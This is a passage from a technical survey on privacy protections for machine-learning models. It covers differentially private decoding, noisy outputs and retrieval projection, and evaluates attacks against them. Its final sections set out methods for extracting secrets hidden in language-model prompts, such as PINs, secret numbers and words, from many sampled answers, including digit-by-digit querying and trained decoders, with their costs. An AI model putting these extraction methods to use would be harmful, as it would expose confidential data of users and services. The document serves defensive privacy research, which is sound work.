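Ordinary temperature sampling provides differential privacy only if something limits how far one record can move the logits. If no record can move any logit by more than Δ, it can change a token's probability by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/T), because the numerator and denominator of the softmax can each change by a factor of up to e^(Δ/T). Each token therefore has ε = 2Δ/T. With Δ = 0.1 and T = 1, the total ε for a 500-token answer is 100 under basic composition, and doubling the temperature only reduces it to 50. Normal training doesn't limit Δ, so a provider that only raises the temperature can't state any ε.

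Private prediction methods enforce a limit while the model is writing. An early and very simple one is by Majmudar, Dupuy and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models*. At each token, they mix the model's distribution q with the uniform distribution u, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

q′ = λq + (1 − λ)u

No token's probability can now fall below (1 − λ)/V or rise above λ + (1 − λ)/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Changing the training data can therefore change a token's probability by at most the ratio of the upper limit to the lower, and the logarithm of that ratio is the ε for one token. With their vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and λ = 0.7, ε is nearly 13 per token.

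Majmudar and colleagues tested the method on a two-billion-parameter model that fills in missing words. They measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text. At λ = 0.7, perplexity was more than 40% higher than without the defence, and ε was about 60 for the few missing tokens in one passage. At λ = 0.2, perplexity was about 350% higher and ε was still around 50, and they call the model unusable. They still describe the guarantees at the weaker settings as reasonable, which is hard to accept because an ε of 60 allows one passage to shift the odds by a factor of 10²⁶. The 40% figure also understates the damage, because at λ = 0.7 three tokens in ten are drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary, which would ruin almost any sentence.

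Later methods replace the uniform distribution with a public model, one whose training didn't include the private data. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) describes one such method, PMixED. The provider splits the private text into 80 parts and trains a copy of the public model further on each. For every token, the system picks each copy with a probability of 3%. It mixes each chosen copy's distribution with the public model's, giving the copy as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture within a set limit of the public distribution. It then averages the mixtures and samples a token. Each record affects only one copy, and the limit restricts how much that copy can change the result. If the system picks no copy, which happens for about 9% of tokens, it samples from the public model alone.

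On Wikipedia text, the public model (GPT-2 small) had a perplexity of 38.63, and a copy trained further on the private text without protection had 25.11. PMixED reached 31.95 at ε = 8, about half the improvement that unprotected training gave. A model that Flemings and colleagues trained with differential privacy at the same ε scored about one point worse than PMixED. PMixED's guarantee is also stricter in one way, because it covers a whole part of the private text rather than one example.

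However, these results cover only 1,024 token predictions, or perhaps 750 words for all users together, while the privately trained model can answer indefinitely. PMixED divides its privacy budget equally among the planned predictions, so planning more of them leaves less for each one and moves the output closer to the public model's. Raising the number to 8,192 increased perplexity by 1.6 points. Flemings and colleagues call the query budget perhaps the method's biggest limitation.

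Their follow-up, *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024), introduces AdaPMixED, which makes a privacy budget last for many more predictions. PMixED counts the worst-case privacy loss for every prediction, although the private copies often agree so closely that removing one would hardly change the output. AdaPMixED calculates the actual change and counts only the resulting loss. It also runs a noisy check on each query and uses only the public model if the private and public distributions are too far apart. It made 99,840 predictions at ε = 5.25 with a perplexity of 29.99, compared with 32.53 for private training at ε = 8. The original PMixED, with a budget for 100,000 predictions, did no better than the public model.

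The two values of ε are not equivalent, because AdaPMixED's depends on the private data. The provider learns it only after answering, and publishing it leaks information unless the provider adds noise to it as well. Flemings and colleagues note that even checking it against a limit leaks some information, so AdaPMixED doesn't meet the strict definition of private prediction. A provider can't simply promise users an ε of 5 and stop answering when the total reaches 5.

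Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026), in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, measured how PMixED's advantage shrinks as the privacy budget has to cover more tokens. They capped the success rate of membership inference at 73%, which corresponds to ε of about 1. When the budget covered 100 tokens, PMixED kept at most 56% of the accuracy that its private copies added to the public model. When it covered a million, PMixED kept between 1% and 3%, and the public model alone answered at least 85% of the queries. PMixED competes with their own method, and they tested it on only about 2,000 articles, which limited it to 32 copies. More data and more copies might improve its results.

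Their own method kept 98% at every length by using a different kind of guarantee, PAC privacy. They train 128 versions of the model on overlapping parts of the private text, with each record in exactly half of them, and choose one version at random as the real one. Every version votes on each token, and the system adds noise only where the votes differ. All 128 versions agreed on more than 80% of tokens, which needed no noise. The guarantee limits how much an attacker can learn on average about which version is real. Differential privacy is stricter because it holds for the worst case. The total leakage allowed still grows with every token, so this system also has to stop eventually.

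Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani also made half of the versions reproduce a memorised token after a certain prompt. With enough noise, an attacker could no longer tell whether the real version was one of them, but the system still produced the token about half the time, whether or not the real version had memorised it. If that token completed someone's phone number, the system would still print the number in about half of its answers, even though the defence hid whether the real version had memorised it.

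### Retrieval with one secret projection

Many services keep private documents in a separate store, search it for each query and give the model the results. The search represents each document and query as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looks for the closest match. Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026), in *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, argue that differential privacy is excessive for this. They instead multiply all the embeddings by one secret random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between them. The search still finds relevant text, but it sometimes returns a near neighbour instead of the best match. They draw the matrix only once, so the randomness is fixed, and the method has no formal privacy guarantee.

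They tried each extraction query up to ten times, assuming the service would block further repeats, and counted a leak if any attempt succeeded. The table shows their results for the usual design, in which the service pastes the retrieved text into the prompt. F1 measures how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Documents and model | Leakage without protection | Leakage with projection | Quality without protection | Quality with projection |
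|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, GPT-2 | 217 items | 3 items | perplexity 1.58 | perplexity 2.05 |
| Court cases, Llama3-1B | 37.92% | 2.16% | F1 97.18 | F1 66.70 |
| Court cases, Qwen3-4B | 21.30% | 2.05% | F1 97.32 | F1 95.43 |
| Web text, Llama3-8B | 358 of 5,000 | 23 of 5,000 | perplexity 2.83 | perplexity 2.96 |

Leakage fell sharply in all four tests, and answer quality suffered badly only with the smaller Llama model. Two stronger attacks adapted their questions over as many as 200 queries. With the projection, the share of targeted passages they recovered fell from 60% to 3% for one attack and from 75% to zero for the other.

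The ten-repeat limit makes this weak evidence about averaging. Averaging ten repeats reduces independent noise by a factor of only about three, and with a fixed matrix an exact repeat retrieves the same document anyway. The study used thousands of different queries, including one for each of the 5,000 web texts, but scored each query separately. The attacks that built on earlier answers stopped at 200 queries, and an attacker could send far more. Yao and colleagues estimate that a million queries would take 92 days on their system, and they leave large-scale tests to future work. It is also unclear why leakage fell so far on web text, where reproducing any stored document counted as a leak. The projection changes which document the service retrieves, but that document still enters the prompt unaltered.

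The same study compared the projection with two methods that use differential privacy. One has 50 subsets of the documents vote on each token. On court cases with Qwen3-4B, it leaked about 3%, with F1 between 88 and 94, but took roughly thirty times as long per answer. The other adds noise to the embeddings. At a nominal ε of 1, it leaked 25.43%, more than the unprotected system. The noise affects only the search, and the retrieved text goes into the prompt without noise, so ε doesn't limit what the answers reveal.

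### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy protects only what differs between the datasets D and D′. In PMixED, that is one part of the private training text. The guarantee doesn't protect against copying the model, because a surrogate model can imitate its general behaviour without depending on any one record. It doesn't protect a password in the prompt either, because the prompt is the same whichever dataset the provider trained on.

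A provider could instead define the guarantee for the prompt, by requiring nearly the same distribution of answers whatever the password is. But an assistant that checks a caller's identity with a customer's PIN has to accept the right PIN and reject wrong ones, so its answers must depend on the PIN more than a small ε would allow. Majmudar and colleagues' uniform mixing covers prompts and weights, because its bound applies to any two distributions, but a bound of around 13 per token guarantees little. *DP-MIND* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies differential privacy to the text of prompts, but it perturbs a user's text before it reaches the service. This protects the user from the service, and does not stop users from extracting the service's secrets.

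Even for training data, the protection weakens when the same fact appears in many records. If an ε of 1 covers one record, the limit for a fact in 20 records is 20, which is practically no limit. The guarantee does not cover the public model. Flemings and colleagues point out that researchers have extracted personal information from GPT-2, the model that PMixED treats as safe to reveal.

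## Experiments with fresh noise on classifiers

Most defences that add noise to a classifier's answers have no meaningful ε, so their designers test them by running known attacks against the noisy model and counting how many succeed. The count depends on how many queries the attacker may send and what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants to know whether one record was in the training data has to determine a single fact, while one who wants to copy the model or find a misleading input has to determine thousands.

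### Identifying training records

DynaNoise, the defence by Forough and Haddadi, adds more noise when the model is more confident, because confident answers tend to reveal the most about membership. For each query, it computes the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. This is zero when the model is certain and ln k when it considers all k classes equally likely. The variance of the noise on the logits is then

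σ² = σ₀² × (1 + λ(1 − H/ln k))

where σ₀² is a base variance and λ controls how much extra noise confident answers get. As a last step, DynaNoise divides the noisy logits by a temperature above 1.

Forough and Haddadi tested the defence on AlexNet, an older image classifier, with two sets of photographs, each with ten classes (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10). They also tested it on DistilBERT, a small language model they trained to label text as positive or negative (SST-2). Each table cell gives the figure without the defence and then with it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

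| Data | Model accuracy | Confidence attack | Shadow-model attack | Likelihood-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% → 78.1% | 61.2% → 50.1% | 63.9% → 50.5% | 61.0% → 53.4% |
| ImageNet-10 | 79.6% → 79.6% | 58.2% → 53.2% | 58.2% → 55.5% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| SST-2 | 86.4% → 86.1% | 51.6% → 50.0% | 55.7% → 50.0% | 53.6% → 50.2% |

In the confidence attack, the attacker classifies a record as training data if the model's top probability for it exceeds 0.9. In the shadow-model attack, the attacker trains a similar model on other data and uses it to learn how answers about training records differ from answers about new ones. The likelihood-ratio attack uses three such models to estimate how probable a given answer would be for each kind of record.

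On CIFAR-10, DynaNoise reduced two of these attacks to guessing and lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the attackers did not adapt to it. Suppose a two-class model gives a training record a probability of 95%. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 lowers this to 81%, so the confidence attack now classifies the record as a non-member, even without noise. Several attacks on SST-2 scored exactly 50.00%, which is what an attack gets by giving the same answer for every record when half of them are members. An attacker who knew about the temperature could lower the threshold.

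When Forough and Haddadi varied the settings one at a time, a higher temperature clearly weakened the attacks, while a larger base variance made only a small difference. Much of the measured protection therefore probably comes from the temperature, which an attacker can undo without averaging. They also trained the attacker's shadow models without the defence, although an attacker who knows the method could add the same noise and temperature to them.

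DynaNoise's remaining protection depends on the assumption that attackers rarely repeat a query. If they do repeat queries, the paper suggests either storing each noisy answer and returning it again, which turns the noise into fixed noise, or adding more noise as the number of repeats grows. The paper also acknowledges that DynaNoise doesn't defend against attacks that use only labels.

Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *Sampling Attacks*, had already shown how repeated queries can make up for missing confidence scores. If a classifier returns only labels and adds no noise, repeating a query exactly returns the same label. Their attacker therefore supplies the randomness by sending many slightly altered copies of a record and counting the labels that come back. The attacker adds a little noise to every pixel of an image, or flips about 1% of the entries in a record made of yes-or-no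 entries, such as a shopping history. The share of copies that get the most common label then substitutes for the confidence score.

They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen training record above a randomly chosen new one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the AUC for an attack with access to the full confidence scores.

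| Data | 10 queries per record | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | With confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Shopping histories | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Texas hospital records | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Places people visited | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Going from 10 queries to 100 helped the attacker a great deal, but going to 1,000 added almost nothing, because the attacker already knew the shares precisely and was limited only by the overlap between training records and new ones. On the three sets of yes-or-no records, the attacker did nearly as well with a hundred labels as with the scores the provider had withheld.

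Rahimian and colleagues then randomized the labels. The classifier returned its predicted label 75% of the time and otherwise picked one of the other classes. At 100 queries per record, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.80 on the location data and from 0.67 to 0.57 on the shopping histories. Honest users would also get many more wrong answers. By the paper's formula, the location model's accuracy would drop from 61% to about 46%.

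More queries should recover what the attacker lost, although the study didn't test this. If a share h of the copies would get a certain label without noise, the expected share with noise is 0.75h + 0.25(1 − h)/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. The expected share rises steadily with h, so the noise doesn't change the order of the records and only increases the sampling error. With the 30 classes of the location data, the attacker needs about 4.4 times as many queries to measure a share of 90% as precisely as without noise, and about 35 times as many for a share of 99%.

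In the same study, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the logits, choosing the largest amount that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. The calculated ε for a single query ranged from about 500 to 10,000, far too high for a meaningful guarantee. The noise still protected well against the two attacks they tried. They suggest that these attacks use very little of the available information, and warn that an attacker could cancel the noise by repeating a query.

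### Copying a model

An attacker who wants to copy a model wastes queries by repeating them, and the *CREDIT* experiment measured how much this worsens the surrogate, the attacker's copy. The noise the owner adds to the model's internal features does little harm to honest users. It lowered a ResNet-50 image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 94.7%.

The experiment fixed the attacker's total number of queries and varied how often the attacker repeated each one.

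| Times each query was sent | Different inputs, as a share of the pool | Accuracy of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 28.3% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 17.2% |

This is about the best case for noise, because a surrogate learns much more from a new example than from a cleaner copy of an old one. However, the attacker who sent every query once got a surrogate with 73% accuracy despite the noise. The table also lacks a comparison with noise-free answers, so the decline may come from the shortage of examples rather than from noise. A surrogate trained on 1% of the inputs might do just as badly if every answer were exact.

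The experiment doesn't test an attacker who buys more queries. With ten times the budget, the attacker could send each original input ten times and average the answers. The surrogate would have the same variety of examples with less noisy answers, and should do at least as well as before. Spending the extra queries on new inputs would probably be better still. *CREDIT* calls averaging "economically impractical", but this depends on the price of a query and the value of the model. In the attack by Chandrasekaran and colleagues on a linear classifier, noise multiplied the number of queries by 41, but the attack still cost under four dollars. A large neural network would cost far more to copy, with or without noise.

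### Searching for misleading inputs

Noise disrupts an attacker most when they are looking for a small change that makes a classifier mislabel an image. The attacker nudges the image in opposite directions and compares the two scores, which are almost identical, so even slight noise can hide which is higher. Honest users hardly notice the noise, because the top class usually scores far above the others.

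Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, measured both the score changes an attacker relies on and the effect of noise on accuracy. On a small CIFAR-10 network, a pair of nudges to the image changed the score of the attacker's target class by 0.0002 on average, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is 50 times larger than the change. On Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.00000005, and the same noise is 200,000 times larger. Yet noise of up to 0.02 barely affected the accuracy of any network they tried.

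The next experiments used published attacks with default settings, each trying to make the network give one particular wrong label. On CIFAR-10, an attack called ZOO succeeded 97% of the time without noise and 10% of the time with noise of 0.01, even with a limit of 100,000 iterations. On ImageNet, the success rate of an attack called NES fell from 100% to 2% with a limit of a million. Rounding the scores gave no protection. On CIFAR-10, both attacks tested worked at least as well when the network returned each score with only two bits of precision.

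An attacker can average here too, but at a high price. The difference between two averages of n answers has variance 2σ²/n. To find the right direction 70% of the time, the attacker needs

n = 2(0.52σ/Δ)²

answers at each of the two points, where Δ is the true difference between the scores. With σ = 0.01 and Δ = 0.0002, n is about 1,400. An attack that tries 1,000 directions would then need about 2.8 million queries instead of 2,000. The attacker has to pay this factor again in every direction, because each nudge poses a new question and earlier averages don't answer it. Someone testing the membership of a single record pays it only once. For the ImageNet figures, n is about 22 billion, which no one could afford.

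Aithal and Li reach an even stronger conclusion in a theorem about repeated queries. They give the number of repeats as

N = (2σ²/F²) × (Φ⁻¹(α) / (e^(2σ²/F² − aβ) − 1))²

F is the score of the target class, β is the size of the nudge, and a measures how steeply the logarithm of the score changes in that direction. Φ⁻¹(α) is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to an error rate of α, which is −0.52 for 30%. For very small noise, this formula agrees with the simpler one above. As the noise grows, 2σ²/F² approaches aβ and N goes to infinity. With their CIFAR-10 values and a = 1, this happens at σ = 0.00002. They conclude that no realistic number of repeats would be enough once σ reaches 0.0001.

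This barrier depends on how the attacker averages. In the theorem, the attacker takes the logarithm of a noisy ratio after each pair of answers, then averages the logarithms. The noise shifts this average away from the true value. An attacker who averages the raw scores first and then takes the logarithm avoids the shift, because the raw noise has a mean of zero. The simpler formula then applies and gives a large but finite result.

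Aithal and Li's experiments also made the attacker's task harder in a way that the theorem leaves out. Scores can't be negative, so they replaced each negative noisy score with its absolute value. If the true score is 0.001 and σ is 0.01, almost half of the noisy scores are negative. After the replacement, a small change in the true score moves the average only 8% as far as it would otherwise. The replacement also narrows the spread of the scores, but the attacker still needs about 58 times as many answers, or roughly 80,000 at each point in the CIFAR-10 example. Aithal and Li accept that enough repeats would cancel the noise in theory, but report that their defence held up in tests with repeated queries.

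Nguyen and colleagues show more clearly when repeating queries helps an attacker, because they varied both the number of repeats and the total query budget. They added noise to the internal features of VGG19, an image classifier, which lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 94.9%. The table shows the percentage of images the network still classified correctly under three attacks, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

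| Attack | No noise, 1,000 queries | Noise, 1,000 queries | Noise, 10,000 queries | Noise, 1,000 queries, ten repeats | Noise, 10,000 queries, ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.6% | 61.0% | 58.4% | 46.7% | 23.1% |
| SignHunt | 3.2% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 31.7% | 17.0% |
| NES | 68.8% | 92.2% | 77.9% | 94.5% | 86.0% |

Giving the Square attack ten times as many queries barely helped when it didn't repeat any. Square changes a random patch of the image and keeps the change if the score falls. Noise makes it keep many bad changes and reject good ones. If it compares each new score with the best so far, one lucky low score can also block real improvements for a long time. Averaging ten answers per change makes each decision more reliable. This helped overall even with a budget of 1,000 queries, which let Square try only 100 changes. Averaging can therefore be worthwhile on a fixed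 budget, although the result for copying a model was the opposite.

NES gained nothing from repeating queries, and with 10,000 queries it did better without any repeats. It already combines the results of many random nudges, so a new nudge cancels as much noise as a repeat and also provides information about another direction.

Noise still gave real protection at the largest budget. Square with 10,000 queries and ten repeats left 23.1% of images correctly classified, compared with 0.1% without noise. But averaging ten repeats reduces the noise by a factor of only 3.2, and the attack was still improving as the budget grew. A test with 100 repeats and 100,000 queries would show whether the remaining protection lasts. Noise on the input, as in the defence by Qin and colleagues, protected the same network less well, and the figure for Square fell from 30.6% to 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues tested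 averaging only on CIFAR-10, so their better results on ImageNet come from attacks without averaging.

The attacker can also strengthen the signal instead of reducing the noise. Making Square's changes to the image six times larger lowered the share of images correctly classified from 61.0% to 54.9%, without any repeated queries. Hiding the scores might not help either. RayS, an attack that uses only labels, left 15.4% of images correctly classified on a slightly noisier version of the network. Nguyen and colleagues remark that RayS beat the attacks that use scores, with or without the defence.

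Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) found in *RobPI* that limiting the attacker to far fewer queries favours the defender. They study services that classify encrypted images without decrypting them. Such a server can count a customer's queries but can't read them, so it can't tell whether two are the same. Their attack alters an image one frequency at a time, starting with the coarse patterns, and keeps each change that moves the scores towards a wrong label chosen by the attacker. Without a defence, it produced that label for 94% of CIFAR-10 images, using about 200 queries each. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the scores and trained the network to tolerate noise. The attack's success rate fell to 8%, and the network's accuracy on unaltered images was 74.6%.

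Next, they let the attacker average up to five answers at each step, while keeping the total at about 300 queries per photograph and about 50 per eye scan in a second, medical dataset.

| Answers averaged at each step | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, eye scans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 14.0% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 10.6% |

Repeating each query a few times and averaging the answers doubled the attacker's success on photographs and more than doubled it on eye scans. With five answers per change, the gain disappeared because the 300-query cap allowed only 60 changes to the image, not because averaging stopped working. An attacker with 1,500 queries could average five answers and still try 300 changes, but the study didn't test this.

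Xue and colleagues propose two countermeasures. The first, noise with a nonzero mean, brought the attack's success on photographs from 16.5% back to just under 10%. This result is puzzling because their attack compares two answers, and a constant shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other, as it does in their own equation for the defence. The second, adding noise one layer earlier, lowered the attack's success only to 14.2%, and the network's accuracy fell to 70.8%.

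### Which results depend on a query limit

In these experiments, the protection from fresh noise depends on limiting queries, and some limits are much easier to enforce than others. DynaNoise works only if an attacker can't send the same record, or a close variant, more than a few times. To enforce that, a provider would have to recognise near-duplicates, which a patient attacker could spread over months. Many ordinary customers would exceed the limit of 300 queries in *RobPI*. By contrast, if every comparison in the ImageNet attacks from Aithal and Li's study really takes billions of answers, the provider hardly needs a formal limit, because the cost alone would stop the attacker. This holds only while the attacker keeps searching for tiny nudges by comparing scores. Any limit per customer is also effective only if attackers can't open more accounts.

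The results that don't depend on a limit come from models that reveal little even in their clean answers, which are the most an attacker can recover by averaging. Rahimian and colleagues attacked undefended classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing, using the full confidence scores, and got AUCs of 0.50 to 0.51. Earlier papers had reported successful attacks on the same data. Rahimian and colleagues attribute the difference to a better network design and to stopping training before the network began to memorise its examples. A stronger attack might still find something in the clean scores, but repeating queries would not help this one.

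Adversarial training changes the model itself, so its effect remains after an attacker averages the noise away. Nguyen and colleagues tested a small CIFAR-10 network against the Square attack with 1,000 queries per image. The network still classified 32.5% of images correctly with adversarial training alone, 37.6% with noise alone and 77.8% with both. An attacker who could remove all the noise would reduce accuracy to roughly 32.5% for the network with both defences and to almost nothing for the network with noise alone.

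## Experiments on text sampled from language models

Unlike a classifier, a language model at temperature 1 already makes a random choice at every token. Researchers can therefore use its ordinary output to test whether randomness can hide a secret from someone who collects many answers. Most experiments look for the secret in the text without changing the sampling, but a few add more noise.

### A PIN behind lists of random numbers

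Bhardwaj and colleagues put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of Qwen3-8B and asked for lists of ten random even numbers at temperature 1. To decide how many lists their attacker should collect, they first tried six amounts on 12 PINs, each time ranking the candidate PINs by how probable each one made the lists.

| Lists collected | Right PIN ranked first | Right PIN in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
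| 3 | 0% | 8% |
| 5 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 8% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 58% |
| 30 | 42% | 58% |

With only 12 PINs, each one counts for 8.3 percentage points, which probably explains the dip at ten lists. The top-five column rises more steadily.

They settled on about 20 lists and ran the attack once on 50 new PINs. It ranked the right PIN first in 24 cases, in the top five in 36, and in the top ten in 42, which matters if a login page allows several attempts. Some failures came from the search rather than the randomness of the lists. Scoring all 10,000 candidates on 20 lists takes 200,000 runs of the model, so they used a shortcut that fully scored only 250 to 320 candidates. In four cases the right PIN was not among those candidates.

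Identifying one PIN out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits of information. Spread over 20 lists, this is about 0.66 bits per list, less than the answer to one yes-or-no question can provide. This is a rough average, since the attack got only half of the PINs exactly right. If the model drew its ten numbers evenly, each list would also contain about 123 bits of randomness. That is nearly 200 times the information about the PIN, yet 20 lists are still often enough to identify it.

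The attacker needs the weights of the model being attacked. When Bhardwaj and colleagues scored Qwen's lists with two other small open models, Phi-3.5-Mini and OLMo-2-7B, accuracy was much lower than with Qwen's own weights. The leak also varies between models. Using each model's own weights, the researchers recovered one of six PINs from Phi and none of six from OLMo.

Stricter instructions reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. One test used five prompts, four each containing a different PIN and one containing no password. Under the usual instruction, a single list of numbers was enough to identify the prompt 79% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. This fell to 60% with an instruction not to let the password affect the numbers, and to 44% with a warning of an audit for leaks. The stricter instructions were tested only on single lists, so it is unclear how many more lists would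 be needed to recover a full password.

### Noise on the number tokens

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested a defence in a small trial. While Qwen3-8B wrote its lists, they added fresh Gaussian noise to the logits of the 22 tokens it uses to form the numbers from 0 to 9999. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, once with noise on only those tokens and once with noise on every token.

| Standard deviation of noise | PINs recovered, noise on number tokens | Perplexity, noise on number tokens | Perplexity, noise on all tokens |
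|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 6 | 8.30 | 8.30 |
| 2 | 1 of 6 | 8.80 | 19.3 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 10.27 | 252 |

Adding noise only to the number tokens seems to give a lot of protection with little loss of answer quality, whereas noise on every token ruins the model. But the trial used only six PINs, and if the noise had no effect, a gap as wide as four PINs against one would still occur about one time in eight. The comparison is also uneven, because the run without noise used 16-bit weights and the noisy runs used 8-bit weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the trial doesn't establish that the defence works. The result for the larger noise is harder to attribute to chance. In the main test, the attack recovered 48% of PINs from the 8-bit model without noise, and at that rate it would miss all six only about 2% of the time.

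They report no run in which the attacker collected more lists to make up for the noise, which would be the decisive test. A rough calculation suggests how many lists that would take. When two tokens are nearly tied, adding independent Gaussian noise to both logits flattens the choice, on average, about as much as raising the temperature from 1 to √(1 + πσ²/4), which is 2.0 for σ = 2 and 3.7 for σ = 4. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the temperature, so the attacker would need about 4 times as many lists for σ = 2 and 14 times as many for σ = 4, or roughly 80 and 270 instead of 20. These figures could be well off because the real choice is among more than two tokens. The attacker would also have to score the lists with the noisy model's average probabilities, which anyone with the weights and σ can simulate. In the trial, the attacker knew σ but scored with the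 clean model.

The small rise in perplexity is also misleading because most of the words in a Wikipedia article aren't numbers. Suppose the model gives the correct next digit a 99% probability and one other digit the remaining 1%. It would write the wrong digit about 9% of the time with σ = 2 and about 22% with σ = 4, often enough for anyone who asked for a date or a sum to notice.

### Commercial models seen only through their text

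The attacker in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* has no access to the model's weights or token probabilities. The researchers gave eight commercial models a secret number of one, two, four or eight digits, told them to keep it private, and sent harmless requests at temperature 1, such as asking for 20 random four-digit numbers. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten answers per secret to each of 18 requests. They trained a small language model, the decoder, to predict the secret from the answers, and tested it on a held-out tenth of the secrets. None of the eight models revealed a secret when asked directly, in 160 attempts.

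| Length of secret | Best results | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 digit | 100% on six of the eight models | 10% |
| 2 digits | Whole secret right 100% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% |
| 4 digits | Whole secret right 82% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6, 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.01% |
| 8 digits | 41% of digits right on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% of digits |

For each model and length, the researchers report results only for the combination of request, decoder and number of answers that worked best. This makes the figures somewhat too high and hides how accuracy grows with the number of answers. All the two-digit test secrets had appeared in the training data, but this is less of a flaw than it sounds because a real attacker could also train on all 100 possible values. Of the 98 different four-digit test secrets, only five had appeared in the training data.

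The 82% comes from an attack that guesses the secret one digit at a time. The attacker asks for a hundred random four-digit numbers, guesses the secret's first digit from them, then asks for a hundred numbers that start with that digit, and so on. This raised the success rate on Claude Opus 4.6 from 44% to 82%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro it succeeded only 23% of the time, compared with 44% for the simpler attack.

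The secret leaks mostly because the models avoid writing it. Across the eight models, those that wrote the secret number less often than chance leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When the researchers put other numbers of the same length in the prompt, the decoder recovered the protected one and did no better than chance on the rest. Avoidance doesn't fully explain the leakage, since GPT-5.4 avoided the secret slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 did but leaked less.

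If a model picked four-digit numbers with equal probability and left out only the secret, an attacker would need about 98,000 numbers, on average, to see every other value. The digit-by-digit attack succeeds with about 400, so Claude Opus 4.6 must also change how often it writes numbers that share some digits with the secret.

Sterner instructions seemed to make the leak worse in Claude Opus 4.6. With a two-digit secret, the decoder got 64% of digits right when the prompt contained a long, formal confidentiality policy, and 5% when it contained only a casual request to keep the secret private. The researchers conclude that with casual wording, the model avoids the secret too little for the decoder to detect. However, they trained the decoder only on a third wording, and 5% is below the 10% expected from guessing, so a decoder trained on the casual wording might find a different pattern. On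 Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy stayed between 66% and 71% whatever the wording.

The two models that resisted the attack on longer secrets, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, used the same temperature as the other six, so ordinary sampling noise can't explain their resistance. They also resisted less completely than the paper's summary suggests. The decoder read one-digit secrets from Grok 4.1 Fast 99% of the time and from GPT-5.4 nano 37% of the time. The paper states that neither model leaked above chance at four digits or more, but it also reports that the first digit of an eight-digit secret was readable more than 30% of the time on seven of the eight models, which must include Grok 4.1 Fast.

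A limit on queries would do little against this attack, because nearly all the queries go to the public model to train the decoder, and the victim's assistant receives only a handful of ordinary requests. Training for the digit-by-digit attack on four-digit secrets took 200,000 queries, which would cost about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. The decoder then works against anyone who uses that model. For two-digit secrets in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the cost was $7.26.

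Secrets can leak through ordinary text as well as lists of numbers. The researchers put a single-digit secret in the prompt, sent requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, and deleted every digit from the answers. A decoder using only the remaining words identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret in 61% of 80 trials, against 10% for guessing. For GPT-5.4, answer length was the best clue.

The evidence is weaker for facts in ordinary language. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 random selections from 15 facts about one invented user and had it write things like work emails. Their decoder recognised 64% of the facts in the prompt, but also wrongly reported 32% of those that weren't. When they limited its false-alarm rate to 2.4%, it found 14% of the facts in the prompt. A language model that only looked for open mentions of the facts found 8% at the same false-alarm rate.

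The study did not test output perturbation. An attacker could train the decoder on perturbed answers as easily as on clean ones, but would need more of them, both for training and from the victim model. The number of extra answers needed is unknown.

### Secret words in stories

A secret can shape a text in ways an untrained reader notices. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word such as "violin" or "patience", told them not to mention or hint at it, and had them write short stories at temperature 1. The same model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given word, where guessing would be right half the time.

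The secret word never appeared in a story, but for five of the seven models the reader was still right 64% to 79% of the time. For example, a story written with "violin" as the secret described finding an old stringed instrument and a bow. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 attempts to name the word from a single story, and succeeded for 14 of 30 stories by Claude Opus 4.6.

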